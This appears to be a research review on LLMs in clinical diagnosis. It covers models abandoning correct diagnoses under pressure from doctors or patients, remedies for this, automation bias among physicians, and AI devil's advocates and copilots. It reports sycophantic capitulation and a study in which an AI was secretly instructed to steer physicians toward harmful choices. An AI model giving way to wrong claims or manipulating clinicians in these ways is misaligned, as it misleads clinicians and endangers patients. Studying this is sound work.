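These disputes used scripted arguments instead of live clinicians. A medical student wrote five supporting points for each, and an experienced clinician checked them. Real doctors argue less tidily, and Lopez and colleagues suspect that this would make models less likely to accept a correct argument. They also didn't measure how the models' answers would affect doctors.

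### What makes a model give way

The content of an argument matters. Twenty of the 21 configurations gave way more often to a plausible wrong diagnosis than to an implausible one. But GPT-4o accepted 78.5% of the diagnoses that only an inexperienced doctor would consider.

Clinicians' reasons had opposite effects on different models. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis 16.5% of the time when the clinician asserted another one without support, and 45.7% of the time when the clinician gave reasons for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 73.9% of the time after a bare assertion and 42.9% of the time after a supported one. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may have treated a bare assertion as an expert's verdict and a supported one as something to examine, though their experiment can't confirm this.

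*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models. When a user challenged a correct answer with a false claim, the models gave way 8.7% of the time if the user offered no evidence and 5.7% if the user cited made-up guidelines. In their written reasoning, the models examined the evidence more closely when it came after they had answered. The same made-up guidelines increased errors when they appeared in the original question.

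A user's claimed rank can sway a model more than the user's reasons do. In Ping and colleagues' trials, the odds that a model would give up a correct answer were 2.62 times as high for a user who claimed to be a physician as for a layperson. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* that GPT-4o abandoned 16% of its correct answers when a user repeatedly asked it to check them, and 96% when the user posed as the "Chief of Medicine". But *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge*, a preprint from May 2026, found that five newer models gave way most often to a medical student, so models may not generally defer to rank.

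The type of question also makes a large difference. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, challenged ten models up to four times with doubts, anecdotes and scepticism about AI. GPT-5 kept its diagnosis throughout in 83.3% of open-ended cases, but on research questions to be answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", it kept its answer only 17.4% of the time. It dropped right answers to these questions more often (88.4%) than wrong ones (68.4%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model of the ten that dropped wrong answers more often than right ones. The models tended to settle on "maybe", which is hard to argue against. If many of the wrong answers were "maybe", this would explain some of the difference between right and wrong answers.

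### Later models

All the models that Lopez and colleagues tested now have successors, some of which give way less often. The May 2026 preprint tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 200 written cases with an agreed correct treatment. The models gave way in 7.1% of responses overall, and in 2.4% to 15.3% depending on the model.

*The Patient Is Always Right* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, October 2026) reports less reassuring results from a tougher test. A simulated patient insisted three times on a wrong diagnosis without adding any medical information. The test covered 1,391 cases and nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

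| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted a wrong diagnosis close to the right one | 10.7% | 15.7% |
| Changed its leading diagnosis when the patient proposed a close one | 29.5% | 41.5% |
| Adopted a disease that the researchers had invented | 0% | 2.8% |

These two models best resisted the patient's belief, but both often switched to a third diagnosis that nobody had proposed. Across all the models, the AI adopted the patient's diagnosis 23.2% of the time. Reconsidering can be sensible when the first answer was wrong, as it often was on the harder cases. On exam-style medical questions, however, both models lost about 12 points of accuracy when the patient pressed a close but wrong diagnosis.

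Even when patients expressed only mild doubt and named no disease, models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before replying. A doctor who says only "I'm not sure about that" could also lead a model to abandon a correct diagnosis.

### Remedies and what they cost

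Lopez and colleagues tested several remedies that a hospital could use without retraining a model. One was to begin the doctor's input with a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning". This eliminated the 10.4-point drop that misleading input had caused in how often GPT-5 without reasoning listed the correct diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 67.3% to 73.0% with misleading input, slightly better than it did alone. The added statement did not remove the benefits of expert input.

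This was one of three similar prompts. Another described the user as inexperienced and prone to errors. Across all three, the share of moderately harmful steps that models repeated in more than half of their runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%. For potentially fatal steps, it fell only from 3.7% to 2.9%. With one of the prompts, GPT-5 repeated 14 of the 27 potentially fatal steps at least once, up from 11, though that could be chance.

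The software could add such a statement automatically, even for doctors who feel sure, since it did no apparent harm when the doctor was right. But the researchers tested it only on doctors' lists, not in arguments, where it might make a model that rarely changes its answer even harder to correct.

Another remedy was to run the model 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This reduced the share of potentially fatal steps that got through from 32.1% to 5.3%, and in 10 of the 21 configurations it removed them all. Of the helpful steps that experts had suggested, it kept 73.1% and discarded 20.5%, and the models had never repeated the other 6.4%. With GPT-4o, 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps survived, because voting removes only occasional errors. Voting could also discard a correct idea that the model raises in only a few runs, and a doctor who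 has missed the diagnosis may need that idea.

With more reasoning, GPT-5 lost between 1.7 and 4.4 points to misleading input instead of 10.4, but it also showed the stubbornness described above. The extra reasoning had no consistent effect on the Claude and Gemini models. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that reasoning models often use their reasoning to justify a wrong suggestion from someone who claims authority. Extra reasoning therefore needs to be tested on each model before anyone relies on it.

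In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) found that simulated patients who favoured a wrong explanation lowered the diagnostic accuracy of six older models by 7 to 39 points. Changes to the prompt helped little. When a different model, o1-mini, read the finished conversation and made the diagnosis, accuracy rose by 10 to 39 points for most of the six. Because o1-mini was built for reasoning and probably diagnosed better than the weaker models anyway, separating the conversation from the diagnosis can't explain the whole gain.

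Developers can also train a model to keep its correct answers under pressure. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on conversations in which an AI kept a correct diagnosis under pressure and explained why. The share of correct answers that the model kept rose from 1.6% to 99.8%. Training it only on examples of good medical reasoning, without the pressure, raised the share to just 6.4%. But when the researchers presented valid evidence against wrong answers, the model trained with their method corrected them only 59.7% of the time. With an earlier training method, Llama made the correction 98.0% of the time but kept only 11.2% of its correct answers under pressure. Reasoning produced much the same trade-off in GPT-5.

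For models that agree too easily, Lopez and colleagues also recommend asking for the AI's diagnosis before revealing the doctor's, although they did not test this. It should keep the AI from silently copying the doctor's diagnosis, but the AI can still give way afterwards. GPT-4o had already named a diagnosis before each argument and still abandoned 97.0% of the correct ones. In Ping and colleagues' trials, models gave way 7.0% of the time when a user challenged a correct answer they had already given, compared with 2.5% when the original question included the false claim. If the AI's first answer stays on the screen during the discussion, the doctor can see when the AI changes its answer and ask which finding led to the change.

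## Do experts accept sound objections and reject bad ones?

Arguing with an AI helps a doctor only if the doctor accepts its good objections, and accepting bad ones may leave the doctor worse off than before. Experiments have mostly tested indirectly whether experts can tell the difference. Researchers show experts an AI's diagnosis and compare how well they do when the AI is right and when it is wrong. The diagnosis is an objection only if the expert had a different one in mind.

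### Three planted errors

Qazi and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, which they report in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that covered writing prompts and critically evaluating the answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, a recommendation from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians could see GPT-4o's original recommendations, while the other half could see a version in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

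*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened through the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals between nerves and muscles. The altered recommendation suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and cited an electromyogram, a recording of electrical activity in the muscles, although the physicians had never received one.

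The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), describes the main outcome, a reasoning score. Physicians named three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then chose a leading diagnosis and listed up to three next steps. If findings earn points separately for each diagnosis, a perfect answer is worth 23 points. Only 2 of those are for the leading diagnosis, while 6 are for findings against a diagnosis, the sort of evidence an opponent would bring up.

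| | Accurate advice throughout | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, although the advice differed in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians with flawed advice averaged about 28 points lower on reasoning in the cases with a planted error. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the gap was presumably larger among those who did.

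Bihorac points out that the trial does not show whether the course helped, because everyone took it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the gap between its two groups combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. Physicians given flawed advice might still have done as well as physicians working alone. The researchers scored only final answers, so it is unknown how many physicians abandoned a correct diagnosis and how many never had one.

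### Would a human adviser have done the same harm?

Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue instead that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, and that how people should respond to advice depends on how skilled the adviser is relative to them.

The first part of this argument has some support. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated advice as highly as a human specialist's. They adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. If physicians treat the two alike, a colleague who gave wrong advice could have done much the same damage as the altered GPT-4o.

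The second part is easiest to see with some numbers. Suppose a physician is right with probability *p* and an adviser with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right,

probability that it is the adviser = *q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)].

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a physician who is right 75% of the time disagrees with an adviser whose errors are independent of the physician's. The chance that the adviser is right is 75% if it is right 90% of the time overall, but only 25% if it is right half the time. The physician should therefore usually defer to the more accurate adviser but not to the other. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, the advice contained errors in half the cases, far more than physicians would expect from a tool they had just spent 20 hours learning to use. Deferring to it may have been a sensible habit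 that led to mistakes because the experimenters had made the advice so unreliable.

This explains why physicians might defer, but an adviser's average accuracy can only help them judge how often to defer. It doesn't help them identify which recommendations are wrong. The physician who received the ALS recommendation could have rejected it without knowing GPT-4o's record, because the electromyogram was missing and the antibodies pointed to another disease.

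If relative skill matters, more experienced doctors should also be harder to mislead, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the mammogram experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings among moderately experienced radiologists from 81.3% to 24.8%. They did hardly better than inexperienced readers, and only the very experienced resisted noticeably more. The experimenters had first shown everyone ten correct suggestions to build trust.

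A deliberately misleading AI can do far more damage in conversation. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) gave 225 physicians an AI that was secretly instructed to steer them towards harmful choices. The physicians made such choices in 49% of the targeted decisions, compared with 2% when the same model was instructed to help. Clinical experience gave no clear protection.

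### A warning from other models

If physicians can't reliably spot bad advice themselves, somebody else could point it out. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up with 72 physicians who had also had AI training. They diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. This time both groups received the errors. One group also saw two cues next to the recommendation:

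1. An accuracy cue stated how often ChatGPT is right on standard medical tests.
2. A case-specific cue gave a percentage and a red, orange or green light for the recommendation on the screen.

The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the researchers planned to set the lights by averaging the confidence ratings that GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave the recommendation. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

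Suppose ChatGPT is right 85% of the time. GPT-5.1 is 95% confident in a recommendation, Claude 60% and Gemini 70%. The average is 75%, so the light is red. GPT-5.1's figure alone would have produced an orange light. The warning is therefore mostly an outside objection, since two of the three raters are models from other companies. Unlike a devil's advocate's objection, it depends on how the raters judge the case.

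The light also signals an objection without giving a reason. A physician who saw a red light next to "ALS" would still have had to notice that the electromyogram was missing. Leaving the diagnosis to the physician has some appeal, but the light helps only physicians who can find the flaw once they know to look for one.

Physicians in the treatment group saw both cues, so the trial can't separate the effect of the light from the effect of the general accuracy figure. The interval is also wide enough to include a benefit of less than two points. The researchers planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating altered text, and it would probably be less likely to doubt a mistake of its own. The other two models might miss such a mistake as well, since Shi and colleagues found that models from different companies often fail on the same questions.

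Errors would also be rarer in practice, so a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms, as with a critic of doctors who are usually right. Physicians may then learn to ignore the warning light.

### Explanations, lists and reasoning

Explaining advice is another way to help experts judge it, but early results were discouraging. In an experiment that Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Working alone, they were right 73.0% of the time. A standard AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3. Most of the gap between good and bad advice therefore came from bad advice making clinicians less accurate. Qazi and colleagues' trial left this question open because it had no unaided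 baseline.

Some clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had relied on. With these explanations, the biased AI lowered accuracy by 9.1 points instead of 11.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a map of the important areas raised it only to 88.5%. Highlighting shows readers which areas the AI relied on but gives them no claim to dispute.

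In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the form of an LLM's explanation affects radiologists' diagnostic accuracy. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of almost 14 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans, typing the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output, with its mistakes left in, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

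| | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | GPT-4's own accuracy | Followed GPT-4 when it was right | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +5.0 points (not significant) | 75% | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | +2.5 points (not significant) | 65% for the first on the list | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 80% | 91% to 94% | 30% |

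The figures are ranges because Spitzer and colleagues separated cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct from cases where it was not. "Followed" means that the radiologist gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, or the first one on its list, so it includes some radiologists who would have reached that diagnosis without GPT-4.

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses more often than those who saw a list, but only about as often as those who saw just a diagnosis (last column). This only partly supports Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that such reasoning helps physicians notice when the model is wrong. The reasoning group's main advantages were that it followed correct diagnoses slightly more often and that it received more of them, because asking a model to reason step by step also tends to improve its answers. The group still did better in a statistical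 analysis that allowed for GPT-4's errors, but its lead over the other two groups was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' backgrounds.

Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses gave GPT-4's first choice most of the time, even when it was wrong. Length can't be the reason, since the lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step explanations 189. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop considering conditions outside it. They cite older research on diagrams of possible faults, in which people failed to notice missing branches. GPT-4 made only four to seven errors in each format, and not always on the same cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, lists of alternatives, the standard way to prevent premature closure, seem to have encouraged it here.

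GPT-4 working alone was more accurate than any of the groups. The radiologists therefore accepted some wrong diagnoses and rejected some right ones. Spitzer and colleagues think lists may do less harm with more accurate models, because physicians would have fewer wrong first choices to follow.

### AI devil's advocates in groups

All of these experts worked alone, but teams make many medical decisions. Team members can talk each other into agreeing, and there may be nobody who wants to argue against the group. An AI could play devil's advocate, as people sometimes do in business meetings, without the social risk a person would face. The experiments on this have used laypeople.

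In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) recruited 350 people online and put them in groups of three, some of which later lost a member. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member first predicted alone. The group then saw the prediction of a statistical model called RiskComp, discussed the case by text chat and decided by majority.

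The researchers had trained RiskComp on data that left out black defendants with few earlier offences. In the cases they used, RiskComp was right 37.5% of the time for these defendants and 62.5% of the time for everyone else. A good objector would have made groups more suspicious of RiskComp specifically when the defendant was black and had few earlier offences.

Some groups had no devil's advocate. The others had one of four, all based on GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. Two opposed RiskComp's prediction and two opposed the group's initial majority. Of each pair, one posted three short criticisms at the start and then stayed silent, while the other took part in the discussion. Whenever somebody posted a message, the interactive version went through three steps:

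1. It checked whether the message gave a reason for or against reoffending. If not, it stayed silent.
2. It checked whether the reason supported the position it was supposed to oppose. If not, it stayed silent.
3. It wrote one or two sentences questioning the reason.

Groups with the interactive devil's advocate that opposed RiskComp made more accurate decisions than groups without a devil's advocate (p = 0.047). The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most roughly 7 percentage points. Neither of the devil's advocates that opposed the majority had a significant effect.

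This is weak evidence. The researchers compared four designs with the control group, and the best of four could easily reach a p-value of 0.047 by chance. When they compared the two targets directly, opposing RiskComp did better than opposing the majority, but not significantly (p = 0.064). None of the four designs significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong, and the gain came mostly from the cases RiskComp was better at. One of the silent critics asked the right question, whether RiskComp was biased against black defendants, but the group had no way to look up the answer.

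The difference between the targets, if it is real, could have several causes. Chiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may not have argued well enough to change a majority's mind, and that criticism of the members' own opinions may have made them less willing to talk. Groups did talk less when the interactive critic opposed them than when it opposed RiskComp. RiskComp was also wrong in about 44% of the cases the groups saw, so an opponent that always attacked it had a much better chance of being right than it would against a more accurate AI.

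Participants did not enjoy the most helpful design. Groups with the interactive opponent of RiskComp wrote about 200 words more than groups without a devil's advocate. Their members rated their own performance lower than participants in any other condition did, although their decisions were the most accurate. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a devil's advocate. They did not report significantly more effort. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument caused discomfort. Some participants complained that the AI kept repeating itself or asked about facts nobody in the group had.

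Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, aimed instead to help a junior member who disagrees with everyone else. They put 48 Korean adults into 12 groups of four and randomly made one person in each the junior. The three seniors had instructions to favour stability, while the junior needed to show ambition. The seniors could also decide whether the junior received part of the payment. Each group chose an employee to promote in one task and a business partner in the other. In one task, GPT-4o summarised the emerging consensus after every eight messages and argued against it. A separate program blocked objections that were too similar to earlier ones, which should prevent the repetition that annoyed Chiang and colleagues' participants.

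| Average rating from 1 to 7 | Juniors without AI | Juniors with AI | Seniors without AI | Seniors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to speak | 3.67 | 4.08 | 5.94 | 6.17 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.92 | 4.68 | 5.50 | 5.84 |
| Satisfied with the decision | 4.08 | 4.96 | 5.72 | 6.19 |
| Mental workload | 4.37 | 4.53 | 3.79 | 3.98 |

The rises in satisfaction were statistically significant for both juniors and seniors. The changes in workload and in how safe people felt were not significant, but with only 12 juniors the study could have missed a moderate effect on either. Juniors still felt much less safe than seniors. The study shows that opposition doesn't have to make people unhappy, at least when it comes every eight messages instead of after each argument. But the ratings can't show whether the groups caught any mistakes, because people can be satisfied with a bad decision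 and the tasks had no correct answer, only a safe option, an ambitious option and a compromise.

### Objections that people can check

The strongest evidence for any one feature comes from the warning-light experiment, which suggests that an objection helps when it appears mainly on doubtful cases. Its participants were physicians, and both groups had access to the same flawed recommendations. The devil's advocates took the opposing side in every case, and the laypeople who argued with them gained little or nothing. These experiments differ in too many ways to compare the two kinds of objection fairly, but the results fit the reasoning that when an objection is raised whether or not anything is wrong, its presence is no evidence of an error, so people have to judge it entirely by its content.

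Experts should be better than laypeople at judging the content of an explanation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports research in which physicians used an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople were more likely to adopt it as theirs. But physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement, particularly when it came with an explanation, so a fluent explanation can evidently replace reasoning that a physician hasn't yet done.

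Asking physicians for their own judgement before they see an AI's advice does not reliably solve this. Bihorac mentions an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI's advice gradually became less reliable. Those who gave their own judgement first were no more accurate overall.

Questions may work better than answers for people who are still learning. Bihorac describes an experiment by Fan and colleagues that analysed results from 389 fourth-year medical students in China. One group practised with an AI that asked them to explain their reasoning and gave no answers, a second with an AI that answered on request, and a third without AI. A week after AI access ended, 24.6% of the first group correctly diagnosed a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of the second and 9% of the third. The test used only one case and measured what students had learned, not whether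 they could judge an objection. Experienced doctors may also need a missing fact more than a prompt to think.

The radiology experiment suggests that one diagnosis with reasons helps experts more than a list of five. The experts must also be able to test those reasons. In the detective debates that Liu and colleagues staged, lay judges who relied on physical evidence were right much more often than the others, although nobody had assigned them to do so. The groups discussing RiskComp could not look up whether it was biased. The physicians with the ALS recommendation could check it against the patient's file, which was in front of them. If someone had objected that the recommendation cited an electromyogram that was not in the file, the physicians could have looked for the test and accepted or rejected the objection within seconds.

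## Do clinicians and patients do better?

Trials with planted errors show how an AI's mistakes can mislead doctors, but not whether doctors do better with an AI in ordinary use, when it is right much more often. An early trial of that question, which Guiducci and colleagues cite in their case for an AI critic, found no clear benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from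 −4 to 8.

GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%, but the physicians gained little from using it. All 22 surviving transcripts show that they did consult it. Goh and colleagues think the prompts may explain part of the gap, because the researchers had refined the prompt for GPT-4 alone, while the physicians wrote their own. Physicians using a chat window also have to decide what to ask, and a physician who is satisfied with a diagnosis has little reason to ask what counts against it.

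### An AI that sets its view beside the doctor's

Some of the same researchers then tested a more structured exchange. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a doctor and tried it with 70 American physicians, nearly all of them in internal medicine. They used the same six cases and the same scoring as the earlier trial. For 43 of the physicians, the AI gave a second opinion:

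1. The physician worked on the case alone, with ordinary references, and wrote down answers.
2. The physician pasted the case and those answers into the system.
3. The AI gave its own analysis, with five possible diagnoses and seven next steps.
4. It then showed a table of all the diagnoses, marking whether each came from the physician, the AI or both, with brief comments on the evidence for and against.
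5. The physician could discuss the case with the AI, and then kept or revised the original answers.

The other 27 physicians pasted in only the case and read the AI's analysis before they answered. They could also see the comparison table.

| | Average score | Gain over ordinary references (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary references only | 75% | – |
| AI as second opinion | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
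| AI as first opinion | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% to 90% | – |

The last row is a range because the paper gives the AI's own score as 90% in its abstract, 87% in its results and a median of 89.5% in its discussion. Physicians with the AI did not outperform the AI alone on any of these figures. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was based on only 30 answers from the AI.

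The trial had no separate group without AI. The 75% comes from the answers that the second-opinion group wrote before seeing the AI's analysis. The group's 6.8-point gain therefore includes any improvement from just looking at the case again, which the trial did not measure.

Even so, the AI helped physicians in this trial, unlike in the earlier one. Physicians without AI scored almost the same in both trials, and so did GPT-4 alone, so a better model can't explain the difference. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design. That is plausible, but the design changed several things. Physicians had to give the AI the whole case, which ensured it had a fair chance of solving it, and they watched a live demonstration first. They were also more used to chatbots. Only 6 of the 70 had never used generative AI, whereas 5 of the 25 physicians given GPT-4 in the earlier trial had never used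 it before. A plain answer from the AI, without the comparison table or comments, might have produced much of the same gain.

Most of the 19 points available for each case were for the list of diagnoses and the evidence. Only four were for the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient. On those four points, the second-opinion group improved in 52 of the 146 cases after seeing the AI's analysis and got worse in 12. The improvements were also larger, adding up to 102 points gained against 13 lost. Eight cases went from zero to full marks, while 11 of the 12 losses were of a single point. The number of cases with full marks rose from 61 to 88, and the AI helped in about 60% of the 85 cases that had started below full marks.

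This is a good ratio, but the AI scored far higher than the physicians on these particular cases. The 12 losses are 8% of cases, and Everett and colleagues point out that anyone deciding whether to use such a system should consider how often losses like these would harm a patient.

### Which opinion should come first

The trial did not find that either order was better overall. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 3.0 points higher, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6, but the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, they scored 8.9 points higher, with an interval from 1.1 to 16. This was a secondary result, and the test treated every case as independent, although most physicians contributed several. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first took an average of 631 seconds per case, compared with 688 in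 the other group, which was not a significant difference.

Besides the order, the two groups differed in how they saw the AI's comments on their reasoning. These appeared automatically for the second-opinion group but were optional for the first-opinion group. If the comments had been the main benefit, the second-opinion group should have done better. It did not, which is weak evidence that the physicians gained more from the AI's own answers than from its criticism of theirs.

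Anchoring could explain an advantage for the first-opinion group. Everett and colleagues cite *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), a study of the order of opinions with veterinary radiologists, for the finding that people anchor on an AI's reading when they see it before making their own. Everett and colleagues suspect that the same thing happened in their trial. Anchoring on an adviser that scores close to 90% will raise the average of physicians who score 75%. It would lower their average if the adviser were poor, so a trial with a strong AI can't show which order is safer.

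The AI also anchored on the physicians' answers. It was told to finish its own analysis before considering them, but they were already in the text it received. Everett and colleagues checked 29 second-opinion cases and found that in 48% of them, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses. As a baseline, they compared physicians' answers with lists the AI had produced without seeing any, and found complete overlap in only 3% of cases. For next steps, the corresponding figures were 52% and 24%. The sample covered just two of the six cases, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap between 48% and 3%.

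When three of the five items on the AI's list are the physician's own ideas, at most two can be things the physician has missed. The physician may also mistake the overlap for agreement. One German trainee interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, who had no senior colleague to ask, described thinking about a case first and then turning to AI because they "really just want it confirmed". Someone who types in a diagnosis along with the case may well have it confirmed even if it is wrong.

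Lopez and colleagues advise getting the AI's diagnosis before showing it the doctor's, which would prevent this copying. The doctor could still answer first if the software withheld the doctor's answers until it had saved the AI's. The trial instead relied on an instruction in the prompt, which the model did not reliably follow.

### A copilot that listens to the consultation

Written cases include all the relevant facts, whereas in a consultation the doctor has to ask for them. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant that works during the conversation. Thirteen family doctors from the Madrid region each spoke with 20 simulated patients voiced by AI. The patients answered questions but volunteered no diagnoses. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, the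 assistant listened and displayed a changing list of likely diagnoses, with suggested questions and examinations.

Doctors ended each consultation by submitting up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, the list included the right diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 points with an interval from 2.7 to 22.6. Their first choice was right in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took about 35 seconds longer. The comparison favored the assistant because the doctors working without it could not look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

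The assistant also ran in the background when doctors couldn't see it, so the researchers could check how often a doctor would have reached the same diagnosis anyway. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's | Suggestion visible | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| When the assistant was right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
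| When the assistant was wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

Doctors who could see a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 57% of cases. Doctors who couldn't see the suggestion made the same mistake in 40% of cases, so much of the agreement came from errors that doctors and AI had in common rather than from automation bias. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Comparing separate judgements from doctors and AI can't expose these shared errors.

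Wrong suggestions may also have displaced some of the doctors' correct ideas. The doctors' first diagnosis was right in 79 consultations with the assistant and 61 without. Subtracting the diagnoses that matched a correct suggestion leaves 6 and 14, which should be the cases where the doctor was right and the assistant wrong. That is 12% of the cases in which doctors saw a wrong suggestion and 30% of those in which it was hidden, though the numbers are small.

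The assistant helped most on hard cases and with doctors who did worst alone. It raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 in the easiest quarter. Doctors who did worst alone gained 35 points, while those who did best had no measurable gain. Reitich's formula predicts this pattern, since people who are usually right have more correct answers to lose. However, Cusacovich and colleagues defined a hard case as one that doctors without the assistant often got wrong. Some of those errors will have been due to chance, so the group with the assistant would look better on these cases even if the assistant had no effect. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory.

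### Alerts in Nairobi's clinics

The largest studies with real patients come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi that handles more than 1,000 visits a day. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship and often have no senior doctor to consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool these clinicians use, AI Consult. It comments on the clinician's own notes and plan, an approach that ATTENDING pioneered.

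1. Whenever the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the symptoms, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends everything recorded so far to GPT-4o.
2. GPT-4o replies with a colour, a reason and a suggested action, usually within three seconds.
3. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a message that the clinician must acknowledge before going on.
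4. The clinician changes the record or leaves it as it is. After a change, GPT-4o checks the record again.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes one of these alerts. A four-month-old boy had a fever and a stuffy nose, and clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought it was a cold. Njeri then got a yellow alert that the boy's heart rate was high, with an instruction to check his heart. The check took only a few seconds with a stethoscope. Njeri heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect.

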